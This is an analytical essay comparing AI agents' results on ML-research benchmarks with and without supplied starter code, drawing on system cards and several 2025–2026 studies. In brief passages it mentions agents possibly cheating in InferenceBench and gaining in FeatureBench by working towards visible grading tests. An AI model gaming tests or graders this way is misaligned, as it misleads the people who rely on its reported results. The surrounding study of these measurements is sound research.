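### What OpenAI's system cards report

AI companies publish safety reports on new models, called system cards, and some include tests of ML research. They are useful here because one team runs both models on all the tasks. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 covers three relevant suites, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a mostly new set.

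| Newer model and comparison | Task | What the agent starts with | Newer model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff | The repository just before the change | Higher |
| | MLE-bench, 30 competitions | Description and data | About the same |
| | PaperBench, 10 papers | The paper | One point lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.5 | Debugging OpenAI's research experiments | An experiment with a real bug | "Meaningfully" better |
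| | NanoGPT, training a small language model faster | A working training setup | "Substantially" better |
| | PostTrainBench Lite | A base model and cached datasets | Better, but with a narrow range of strategies |

GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks that involve editing existing code, but not on tasks that involve building systems. We'd expect this pattern if starter code helped GPT-5.2 more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but differences between the tasks could also explain it. OpenAI notes elsewhere in the card that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue work across several context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once). That should help most on long jobs, such as replicating a paper or working on a Kaggle competition for a day. The code-editing tasks are probably shorter, and they are graded on whether the agent's code passes hidden tests, which doesn't require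 training a better model.

For GPT-5.6, the closest match between the two kinds of task is NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite. Both involve training a language model on one H100. In NanoGPT, the agent changes a working setup so that it reaches a target quality sooner, and the score is the fraction of training time saved:

$$\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38%, meaning it needs a little over a quarter of the original training time. PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent five hours to improve a model, and the score is how far it closes the gap to the version that the model's developer trained as an assistant. A score of 1 there means matching the developer's version, while on NanoGPT it would require training a model in no time.

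GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in both. On PostTrainBench Lite, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra model often fell back on a few strategies and could not reliably design a full training recipe. This is the most direct support in either card for the view that agents are better at editing, but it is weak because the scoring on NanoGPT gives no reason to look for the same fault. An agent could score very well there by always trying the same few tricks to speed up a training script.

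The results in the two cards can't be combined into one series either, because OpenAI changed most of the tasks between them and its revised MLE-bench lets agents see their test score up to three times, which the original did not allow.

### Do the rankings agree?

If working code helped some agents much more than others, they would rank differently on tasks with supplied code than on from-scratch tasks. Du and colleagues' results allow a small test of this. Besides running MLE-Bench Lite, they gave seven models a short Python program that prompts GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, to solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The models had four hours to improve the program, for example by making it prompt GPT-4.1-nano several times and check the answers. The models could measure their progress on the 2025 problems, and Du and colleagues then tested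 the final programs on problems from three other years. The original program got 20.0% of those right.

| Model | From scratch: MLE-Bench Lite medal rate | Supplied code: accuracy of the improved program |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 48.1% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 43.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| MLExpert before reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 38.1% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 23.3% |
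| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 18.5% |

The seven models rank in nearly the same order on both tasks. Of the 21 pairs of models, three are tied on MLE-Bench Lite, and 17 of the other 18 have the same order on both tasks. The exception is Qwen and Ornith, which are only 1.5 points apart on MLE-Bench Lite. The rank correlation is 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

This is limited evidence because the supplied-code results come from a single task, with one final program per model. Three of the seven models are the same model at different stages of training. The models range from weak to very strong, so almost any two reasonable tests would separate GLM-5.3 from Ornith.

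Ornith's result shows that starting with code doesn't guarantee progress. Its final program still called GPT-4.1-nano only once per problem and answered slightly fewer problems correctly than the program it had been given.

For comparison, two from-scratch suites can be checked for agreement with each other. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) lists MLE-Bench Lite results for several recent models in general-purpose scaffolds. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists PostTrainBench results for four of the same model-scaffold combinations, with Qwen3-4B as the only base model.

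| Agent | MLE-Bench Lite | PostTrainBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 72.7% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 72.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 68.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 63.6% | 30.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks last on one suite and second on the other. Excluding the tie for first on MLE-Bench Lite, only three of the five remaining pairs of agents are in the same order on both suites, even though neither supplies code. The four agents' scores are much closer together than those of Du and colleagues' seven models, so more differences in ranking are to be expected. On MLE-Bench Lite, one competition is worth 4.5 points, and first and last place are two competitions apart.

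The rankings show no sign that supplied code favours some agents over others. Agents that build well also tend to edit well, at least when their overall abilities are far apart. Starter code could still have a large effect, if that effect is about the same for every agent, or it could have no effect.

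## What happens when the amount of supplied code changes on the same task?

A few experiments keep the task fixed and change how much of its code the agent gets. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount in the smallest steps. In its benchmark, AutoExperiment, agents get the finished code of published ML papers with one or more functions deleted, and have to write the missing functions.

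### Deleting functions from finished research code

The code comes from four papers that other researchers had already replicated in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. One paper is about making image generators more inclusive, two are about explanations of what image classifiers look at, and one is about fairness in recommendations. From this code, Kim and colleagues picked out 85 functions that the experiments can't run without. The functions average 26 lines, and each paper has between 14 and 33 of them.

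Each task removes the contents of one or more functions from one paper's code and leaves a description of what they should do. There are 85 tasks with one function missing. Kim and colleagues tested a random 94 of the 977 possible pairs of missing functions, and about 100 combinations each for three, four and five missing functions.

The agent receives the rest of the code, the paper with its numerical results removed, a working software environment and the command that runs the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. It is limited to 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model calls, however many functions are missing.

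In one run, GPT-4o had to write a function that penalises an image classifier for relying on parts of a picture outside the marked object. It found the formula in the paper, wrote the function and ran the experiments, which crashed because some of the numbers were in the GPU's memory and others were not. The agent fixed this and ran them again. The agents' first attempt failed to run 69.4% of the time. When Kim and colleagues made GPT-4o follow a fixed sequence of steps with no chance to debug, its pass rate with one function missing fell from 35.3% to 8.3%.

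The pass rates fall steeply when a second function goes missing:

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | First rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models score close to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark becomes much harder as it approaches replication from scratch, even for the best models of the time.

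### Harder work, or just more of it?

An agent that has to write two functions has two chances to fail. Suppose it gets each function right with probability *p*, regardless of the other one. It then gets *n* functions right with probability

$$P_n = p^n$$

The last column of the table shows this prediction for two functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops 27 points, from 36.5% to 9.6%. We'd expect 23 of those points if the second function were as hard as the first and the agent had to get both right.

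The remaining gap of about 4 points could easily be chance. With 94 tasks, a true pass rate of 13.3% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The 36.5% is also an estimate, from 85 tasks, and including that uncertainty raises the standard error to about 5 points. All four models scored below the prediction, but they all faced the same 94 pairs, so an unusually hard set would lower all their scores. GPT-4o-mini had the largest relative shortfall, passing two tasks when the rule predicts about seven.

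The results with five missing functions add almost no evidence. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets one function right 36.5% of the time, it should get all five right 0.65% of the time, so we should expect near-zero scores even if missing code did no harm beyond giving the model more to write.

The rule is crude and could be wrong in a few ways, most obviously because functions differ in difficulty. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4o passed at least once on 48.2% of them. If every attempt at every task had a 35.3% chance of passing, the figure would have been 89%, so GPT-4o can evidently write some of the functions but many others are too hard for it.

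This changes the prediction only slightly unless the passes are concentrated in the largest paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 31 of the 85 single-function tasks. In the extreme case, it can always write those 31 functions and never the others. If its pass rate is the same on all four papers, it can then write both functions in 12.3% of the possible pairs. If the 31 passes are instead spread evenly, about eight per paper, the figure is 10.7%, the lowest possible. The prediction rises if the passes are concentrated in the largest paper, which accounts for 39% of the single functions but 54% of the pairs. With 20 of the 31 there, for example, it would be about 21%, and the observed 9.6% would look like a real loss. Settling this would require the pass rates for each paper.

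The fixed budget is a more serious problem. An agent with two functions to write has half as many actions, minutes and dollars for each, and some of the models were already near their limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent an average of $0.90 per task out of the $1 allowed, and GPT-4o-mini took 23.9 of its 30 minutes. Results below the prediction could therefore mean that the agents ran out of money or time.

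Kim and colleagues also check more results when more functions are missing, with an average of 6.1 experiments per task when one is missing and 8.7 when two are. The experiments for a pair are the ones that use either function, so if both functions would pass alone, the pair should usually pass too, unless small errors add up to more than 5%. However, the extra experiments take up some of the 30 minutes.

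These results don't rule out that the missing code makes each function harder to write correctly. With nine passes in 94 tasks, the success rate per function could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%, compared with 36.5% when only one function was missing. AutoExperiment is too small to detect a fall to 25%, which would be a substantial loss.

Supplying the second function has a large effect, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log-odds of success by about 1.7. The calculation suggests that most of this increase comes from the agent having less work to do. Because from-scratch tasks require more work, an agent would do worse on them even if it were equally good at writing new code and working with existing code.

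AutoExperiment also tests only cases where much of the code is supplied. Even with five functions missing, the agent still has at least nine of the paper's key functions, the folder structure, the data handling and the command that runs everything. And its task is to complete code that somebody else designed, not to improve a baseline that already runs.

### Information that is only in the code

Supplied code might also help because it contains information, and Kim and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first removed the paper. With one function missing from the code, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of the tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it, so the paper made little difference. In the runs, they found that agents could often work out a missing function from the others and tended to imitate the surrounding code more than follow the paper's text.

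As more functions were removed, GPT-4o's results fell faster without the paper than with it, and without the paper it failed every task with four functions missing. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the paper matters more as more code is removed. That is plausible, but the complete failure at four is weak evidence for it, because at a success rate of 34.1% per function, GPT-4o would be expected to pass only about one in 100 of those tasks.

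The second test is more convincing, though Kim and colleagues report it only in an appendix. They asked the model to write one missing function and varied how much of the other code it could see. The pass rate was 13.9% when it saw none of the other code, 36.1% when it saw all of it, and 41.7% when it saw only the most similar pieces, which an automatic search selected. The percentages fit a set of 36 tasks, so the first two rates are probably 5 and 13 passes, a difference of about 1.3 in log-odds. The amount of work is the same in both cases, because the model writes one function either way.

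In a more extreme example from outside ML, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and public support for social policy. They tested each agent with five different amounts of material. Both agents reproduced the coefficients exactly when the material included the original code. Without it, Claude Opus 4.7 matched fewer than 1% of them and GPT-5.5 matched 39.4% at best.

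The agents were reasonably good at statistics. From a description of the methods alone, they got the direction and significance right for 68.6% and 77.8% of the coefficients, and for more than 91% once they also knew the statistical model. But the original researchers made four choices about the data that can be found only in their code, not in the paper or its supplement. In one survey, for instance, an income of 999,996 means the person didn't answer, and the analyst has to decide what to do with those people.

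An agent can therefore fail to replicate a paper from scratch because the paper is incomplete. This is probably a smaller problem in AutoExperiment, where Kim and colleagues chose papers whose text closely matches the code. PaperBench's addenda are meant to prevent it. Any comparison between an agent that gets the code and one that gets only the paper still needs care, because the first agent also knows more about what it is supposed to do.

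### A working server or an empty workspace

Nobody seems to have repeated AutoExperiment's gradual deletions with 2026 models. FrontierCS 2 and ResearchGym also remove code from repositories but do not vary the amount. The test would be much more informative with stronger agents. An agent that writes single functions correctly 90% of the time should get five right 59% of the time if its errors are independent, so a further drop from missing context would be easy to see.

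The available 2026 evidence is coarser. The closest comparison with and without starter code is an experiment near the end of *InferenceBench* (2026). In this benchmark, an agent has two hours on one H100 to set up a server for a given language model and make it as fast as possible. Normally the agent gets an evaluation script but no server. In this experiment, it started with a working server built on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The prompt described the server as correct but untuned. The other conditions were the same.

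Each agent had three runs on each of four speed tests. A run is valid if the server works at the end, the model still answers accurately enough, and the agent hasn't cheated. Invalid runs count as a speed-up of 1, which means no faster than a plain server written in PyTorch, a standard ML library.

| Speed-up over plain PyTorch | GPT-5.4, nothing supplied | GPT-5.4, server supplied | Claude Opus 4.7, nothing supplied | Claude Opus 4.7, server supplied | vLLM with default settings | Automated search over vLLM settings |
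|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long prompt | 3.53 | 3.71 | 1.07 | 4.31 | 1.25 | 4.37 |
| Writing a long answer | 2.24 | 4.08 | 1.00 | 8.64 | 2.25 | 15.23 |
| Many requests at once | 25.84 | 27.41 | 19.02 | 35.22 | 48.69 | 46.70 |
| A mixture | 3.25 | 3.48 | 1.27 | 2.81 | 1.96 | 5.69 |
| Valid runs | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 | | |

Claude Opus 4.7 gained far more from the supplied code than GPT-5.4 did. It had often failed to produce a working server, so it had more to gain from being given one. Its valid runs rose from 5 to 11, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time. Its geometric mean speed-up over the four tests rose from 2.25 to about 7.8, overtaking GPT-5.4's, which rose from 5.08 to about 6.2. Supplied code clearly favoured one agent here, whereas the rankings in the comparisons between suites showed no sign of such an effect.

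Most of the improvement probably comes from avoiding failures, but perhaps not all of it. On the test with many simultaneous requests, Claude Opus 4.7's three runs without a supplied server had similar results (standard error 0.94), so all three must have produced a valid server. Its speed-up was still almost twice as high when it was given a server. The supplied code therefore seems to have helped with the optimisation itself, though three runs is a small sample.

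However, the agents typically made one or two small changes to the server's settings, checked that it still worked, and then left it alone to avoid breaking it. The median number of different configurations they tried rose from one to two. They rarely tried another program in place of vLLM, although one alternative, TGI, was much faster with many requests at once. An automated search over vLLM's settings beat both agents on every test in the same two hours, though Claude Opus 4.7 almost matched it on long prompts.

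With many requests at once, both agents' final servers performed well below vLLM with its default settings. Either the supplied server was already slower than the defaults or the agents' changes made it slower. In both cases, the result doesn't look like great skill at improving supplied code.

### Taking away the instructions or the experiment runner

In *TSFLAB*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) supplied a much larger package and then removed parts of it. The package, TSFLab, contains code and instructions for research on time-series forecasting, such as predicting electricity use from past use. It includes a written guide to the usual procedures and their pitfalls, a catalogue of existing models with reusable parts, and an experiment runner that loads the data, trains a model and evaluates it.

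The agents, which used GPT-6 Luna in Codex, had to reproduce the results of four recent papers without public code. They had three attempts at each paper and four hours per attempt. AI reviewers then checked whether the agents had run all the experiments and followed the correct procedure. They could accept an attempt even if its numbers didn't match the paper's.

| What the agent had | Accepted attempts, out of 12 |
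|---|---|
| All of TSFLab | 12 |
| TSFLab without the catalogue | 8 |
| TSFLab without the experiment runner | 5 |
| TSFLab without the guide | 3 |
| TSLib, a library of forecasting models | 10 |
| TFB, a framework for comparing forecasting models | 7 |
| An empty directory with PyTorch installed | 8 |

Without the guide, the agents wrote their own data loaders, although TSFLab's was still in the package, and every rejected attempt split one of the datasets wrongly. Forecasting papers conventionally use only the first 20 months of this hourly dataset: twelve for training, four for choosing settings and four for testing. An agent that splits the data differently can still train a good model, but its error can't be compared with the published one.

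Without the experiment runner, the agents wrote their own training and evaluation code, and the mistakes now occurred in the evaluation. Some agents chose settings by looking at the test scores, which makes a model look better than it is. Others averaged the errors of separate batches of data, which gives the wrong overall error if the batches differ in size. Neither mistake crashes the code, and the final number looks reasonable.

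The largest drop came from removing the written instructions in the guide while leaving all the code in place. With the code but no guide, the agents did worse than with an empty directory (3 accepted attempts against 8). This could be chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten and there are only four papers. But the agents also did no better with TFB than with an empty directory, mostly because they replaced the requested methods with substitutes. A large body of supplied code isn't much use unless the agent can identify which parts to rely on.

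Unlike in AutoExperiment, the supplied code didn't save agents much writing. Across the reproduction attempts, agents with all of TSFLab added 148 lines of code on average, compared with 131 for agents starting from an empty directory. But they got closer to the published results, with 73% of individual results within 10% of the paper's error, compared with 21% to 46% for agents given TSLib, TFB or an empty directory. TSFLab seems to have helped mainly by specifying how to run and score an experiment, as the evaluation scripts in many starter packages also do.

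A software benchmark offers some support for this. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add features to open-source Python packages, several of them ML libraries, and graded the results with hidden tests. When they showed agents the tests on a set of 30 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10% to 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63.3%. Some of this improvement surely came from agents working towards the exact grading conditions, but the gains are large given that the tests contain none of the feature's code.

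FeatureBench also has tasks in which the agent builds a feature without the surrounding package, and Zhou and colleagues present these as the same test with the code removed. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 13.9% of the tasks with the package and 5.9% of those without it. This comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of starter code. The percentages imply 166 tasks with the package and only 34 without it, so most tasks have no counterpart, and 5.9% is two solved tasks. Several models also passed a larger share of individual tests without the package.

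*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) has a similar confound. Its agents built whole software packages and scored 0.495 with a stock of reusable components, while Claude Code scored 0.317 from scratch with the same model. The components came with a different scaffold, so either could explain the higher score.

### When supplied code makes agents worse

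In all of these experiments, the supplied code was correct, even where it was incomplete. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of incorrect code on general software engineering tasks. Each agent tried the tasks from two starting points. One was the normal one, with no earlier work on the task. The other included work that a different agent had declared finished but that failed the hidden tests. The new agent got the same request in both cases and wasn't told about the earlier attempt.

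The inherited work was often nearly right. On DeepSWE, the larger of the two sets of tasks, the median starting point already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Even so, all five agents did much worse with it:

| Agent | Success with no earlier work | Success with another agent's flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
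| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

For GLM-5.3-Flash, the starter-code effect is about −2.5 in log-odds, larger in size than the benefit of a supplied function in AutoExperiment. Both columns cover the same tasks, so the drop can't come from including only tasks that at least one earlier agent had failed.

Li and colleagues found that the agents inspected the inherited changes and then mostly accepted them. No agent discarded the work and started over. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the agents passed most of those tests when they built from scratch. The agents that kept the most earlier code also had the largest drops in performance. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the code, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the code without changing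 any files.

Supplying correct code can also lead agents to duplicate it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests on the same software package. When they could see the full source of their earlier work, they tended to rewrite the same logic instead of calling it, with a duplication rate of 70.7%. The rate was 46.7% when they saw only a summary of how to call each function. Pass rates were about the same.

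The starter code in MLAgentBench and RE-Bench is safer than the code Li and colleagues' agents inherited, because the agent knows it is a baseline to beat. The agents in InferenceBench also knew this but still changed very little. An ML baseline with a hidden mistake in its data handling would be closer to the SWE-Residual case, and an agent that trusted the baseline could spend its whole budget tuning a model on the wrong data.

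## Are the tasks without starter code simply harder?

In the four original benchmarks, the tasks without starter code mostly involve more work or have a higher pass mark, so agents would score lower on them even if the missing code did no harm. For example, replicating a research paper takes an expert days, while widening the layers of a small image classifier is a short exercise. Estimates of how long the tasks take people give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Several newer benchmarks also help separate difficulty from the lack of starter code, because they supply code and are still hard.

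### Medal rates on short and long competitions

None of the MLE-bench competitions comes with code, so starter code can't explain differences between them. Chan and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how long they thought an experienced ML engineer would need for a sensible solution. The share of attempts that won a medal drops sharply above two hours:

| Agent, all in the AIDE scaffold | Under 2 hours (22 competitions) | 2 to 10 hours (38) | Over 10 hours (15) |
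|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

o1-preview's log-odds of a medal are about 1.7 lower on the medium competitions than on the short ones. The launch scores of MLAgentBench (37.5%) and MLE-bench (16.9%) differ by only 1.1 in log-odds. Success can therefore drop more between tasks a few hours apart in length than between the two benchmarks, even with the same agent, the same grading and no starter code.

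This gap has shrunk only a little as scores have risen. If the March 2026 record of 77.78% overall and the 90.91% on the 22 shortest competitions come from the same runs, the record holder won medals in about 72% of its attempts at the other 53. That rate is still 1.3 lower in log-odds than its rate on the 22 shortest.

Above two hours, the estimates no longer predict much about how well the agents do. o1-preview did about as well on the longest competitions as on the medium ones, and GPT-4o did slightly better on the longest. One likely reason is that a medal depends on how the other competitors did. A problem that takes an engineer two days was probably hard for most Kaggle competitors too, so a modest result may have been enough for bronze. The estimates also cover only the time needed for a sensible solution, while people often spend weeks or months on a Kaggle competition.

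The kind of problem also matters. o1-preview won medals in 42.9% of its attempts at signal processing and in none of its attempts at image segmentation or object detection. Agents also did better on competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 than on later ones. Remembering old solutions doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for GPT-4o. When Chan and colleagues rewrote all the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, its medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the original descriptions.

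### Eight hours of work, or several days

Kwa and colleagues set the hours for RE-Bench differently. For most of the longer tasks in their study, they timed people who were trying to reach a target and averaged the times of those who succeeded. On RE-Bench, people were told to get the best score they could in a fixed eight hours, so Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and used the average score as the pass mark.

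A skilled person given eight hours passes a RE-Bench task about half the time. All seven tasks get this same rating, although some are surely harder than others. The people who attempted them could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues think may have raised the pass mark.

PaperBench gives only a rough estimate that replicating one of its papers takes an expert at least several days. The ML PhDs who attempted three of them were still far from full marks after 48 hours. The estimate is for a complete replication, but an agent can earn a fair score with much less work.

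These figures also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave a few problems from their own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The people who attempted RE-Bench came from a similar pool of contractors, so someone who already knew the starting code would probably need less than eight hours.

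The number of hours a task takes people can fail to reflect difficulties that matter more to agents. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models did worse on "messier" tasks than on other tasks of the same length. After reading the runs, they thought that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information. MLE-bench gives agents no scores and PaperBench gives them no feedback from the graders, so both may be harder for agents than the hours suggest.

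### What a longer task should cost an agent

We can use the human times to estimate how much an agent's success should fall on a longer task. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each agent:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and *β* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. They found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. If five is typical, the model should complete tasks five times as long as *h* only 20% of the time, because the curve is symmetrical. Each doubling in length then lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6.

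Suppose an agent passes half of a set of eight-hour tasks. If a PaperBench replication takes a person 40 hours and we set a similarly strict pass mark, we'd expect the agent to pass about 20% of the time based on task length alone.

However, the eight-hour figure for RE-Bench is for people who were given the starting code. If writing that code themselves would have taken them another eight hours, the same task without it would be a 16-hour task, and an agent that passed half the time with the code should pass about 35% of the time without it.

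Researchers could find the real figure only by timing people on the same tasks without the code. Until someone does, the best available comparison is between RE-Bench and the medium competitions in MLE-bench, which are nominally similar in length. In the early pass rates that Stanford AIMS Lab lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on RE-Bench (9%) than on the medium competitions (2.6%), while o1-preview did worse (1% against 8.8%). The scaffolds and the versions of Claude differed, but these results show no sign of a consistent advantage for supplied code.

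More recent scores are higher for supplied code. Claude Opus 4.6 passes 97% of RE-Bench runs, while the MLE-bench record on the 53 longer competitions is about 72%. Different pass marks could explain the gap. On RE-Bench, an agent has to beat the average contractor's result from one day of work. In a large Kaggle competition on MLE-bench, it has to finish in the top 10% of a field where many people worked for weeks.

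### Rewriting a record-breaking script

If starter code made tasks easy, agents would do well whenever they had it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of this. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes over 21 successive records.

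Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the steps between records into tasks. The agent gets the complete training script of one record and has to match the speed of the next. If *tᵢ* is the training time of the supplied script, *tᵢ₊₁* the time of the next human record and *t*′ the time of the agent's version, the score is

$$\text{fraction of speedup recovered} = \frac{t_i - t'}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

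If the supplied script takes ten minutes, the next record takes eight and the agent's version takes nine, the agent has recovered half the speedup. RE-Bench uses the same kind of scale, with its reference solution in place of the next record.

Zhao and colleagues gave agents a fast, working script to improve, and all of them fell well short of the human result. They tested four models from early 2025 in five versions of a search scaffold. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The hints explained what the next record had changed, as pseudocode (an outline of the program), a plain-English description, or a short paper. The best model, o3-mini, recovered about 40% with the pseudocode and at most 46% with all three.

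The averages don't show how often the agents made almost no progress. Zhao and colleagues also averaged only the middle half of the runs, which excludes unusually good or bad results. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered almost none of the speedup. Claude could find large speedups, but many of the versions it wrote crashed.

In a further experiment, o3-mini had all three kinds of hint but had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of the human records. It recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first task. On the second, it recovered only 20%, compared with 60% when it started from the human script, and on the third it recovered nothing. Some of this drop may occur because an agent that falls short of one record starts the next task with a slower script. Still, the results suggest that good human code helped this agent a lot, even though its scores with that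 code were low.

### Strong baselines and open research problems

A supplied program is easy to improve if it is weak. In MLAgentBench, the CIFAR-10 script trained a small network that any ML student could improve, but other suites supply the best methods researchers have found.

The tasks in *MLRC-Bench* come from seven research competitions on problems such as predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a model forget part of its training data. A score of 100 matches the best human entry. The best agent averaged 9.3, mostly because it scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction. It scored between −1.1 and 5.6 on five of the seven tasks. Each task score is the best of eight attempts.

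Some agents made the baseline much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 on the forgetting task because its method treated removing the unwanted data and keeping the useful knowledge as separate goals. Giving agents ideas from top entries or research papers didn't reliably help. GPT-4o averaged 5.4 without these ideas and 3.5 with them.

Each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* comes with at least three complete methods by human researchers, including the strongest that the benchmark's designers could reproduce. On each measure, the worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Because different methods can win on different measures, the best single method averages 42.6 across the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the five models that attempted every task, at 36.0. The first versions of its methods to be tested averaged 28.1.

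The agents could see the code of the best human method, so an agent that submitted it unchanged would have scored about 42.6 and beaten all five models. They didn't do this because their instructions asked for a new method. Some of the weaker models improved when the instructions asked them to tune an existing method instead, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.6 did beat the best human methods on average in two of the twelve areas, robotics and optimisation.

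Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat. An agent using GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model calls per run to find a better method, with three runs per paper. The table shows one measure for each:

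| Problem | Agent, best of three runs | Best supplied method | Paper's removed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing text about materials science (F1 score) | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions about time series (explanation score) | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
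| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning (average return) | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the best supplied method in only one of 15 runs, on the time-series problem. In that run, it also beat the method from the paper, but it did worse than the supplied method on a second version of the explanation score.

In both ResearchGym and MLAgentBench, agents start with supplied code and try to improve its result. GPT-5 succeeded in 6.7% of runs on ResearchGym, while Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 37.5% on MLAgentBench, a difference of about 2.1 in log-odds. GPT-5 had the lower rate even though it is a much newer model and any improvement counted in ResearchGym, whereas MLAgentBench required more than 10%. The difference is very uncertain because GPT-5 had only one success in 15 runs. Still, the strength of the supplied code seems to matter at least as much as whether any is supplied.

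Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the idea behind the removed method. On the image-class problem, the agent implemented the idea correctly and reached 78.5% accuracy, still below the supplied method. On the reinforcement-learning problem, it described the idea well, but its code for generating extra training data never produced any. The researchers conclude that the agent had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. This suggests that writing new code was part of the difficulty of these tasks, even though the agent had a repository to put it in.

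The five newer models in the MLS-Bench comparison and the agents in ResearchGym all predate mid-2026, and the agents in the speedrun and MLRC-Bench experiments are even older. Current models would probably score higher. A more recent benchmark shows how well they do with supplied code.

### Beating published code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 48 tasks based on research in 13 areas of computer science. Fifteen are in ML or ML systems, and the rest cover subjects such as databases, cryptography and robotics. In nearly every task, the agent gets the code that researchers released with a paper, without the part that implements the paper's main contribution. It has to write its own version of that part and beat the original.

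One task uses a method that speeds up AI video generation by estimating part of the computation instead of doing all of it. Mang and colleagues deleted the functions that choose what to estimate and do the estimating. The rest of the program still calls these functions, which shows where the agent's code has to fit. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the original's time on every test video and stay close to the original on three measures of image quality.

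The agent has five hours and can send in a version of its code at any time. A separate judge program runs that version on a development set and returns a score, along with the number of tests that met each requirement. The agent never sees the original code or the final tests. It chooses one version to submit and passes only if that version meets every requirement on every final test.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. Sixteen tasks were not passed by any agent. Since each agent attempted each task once, Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed 28 of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed.

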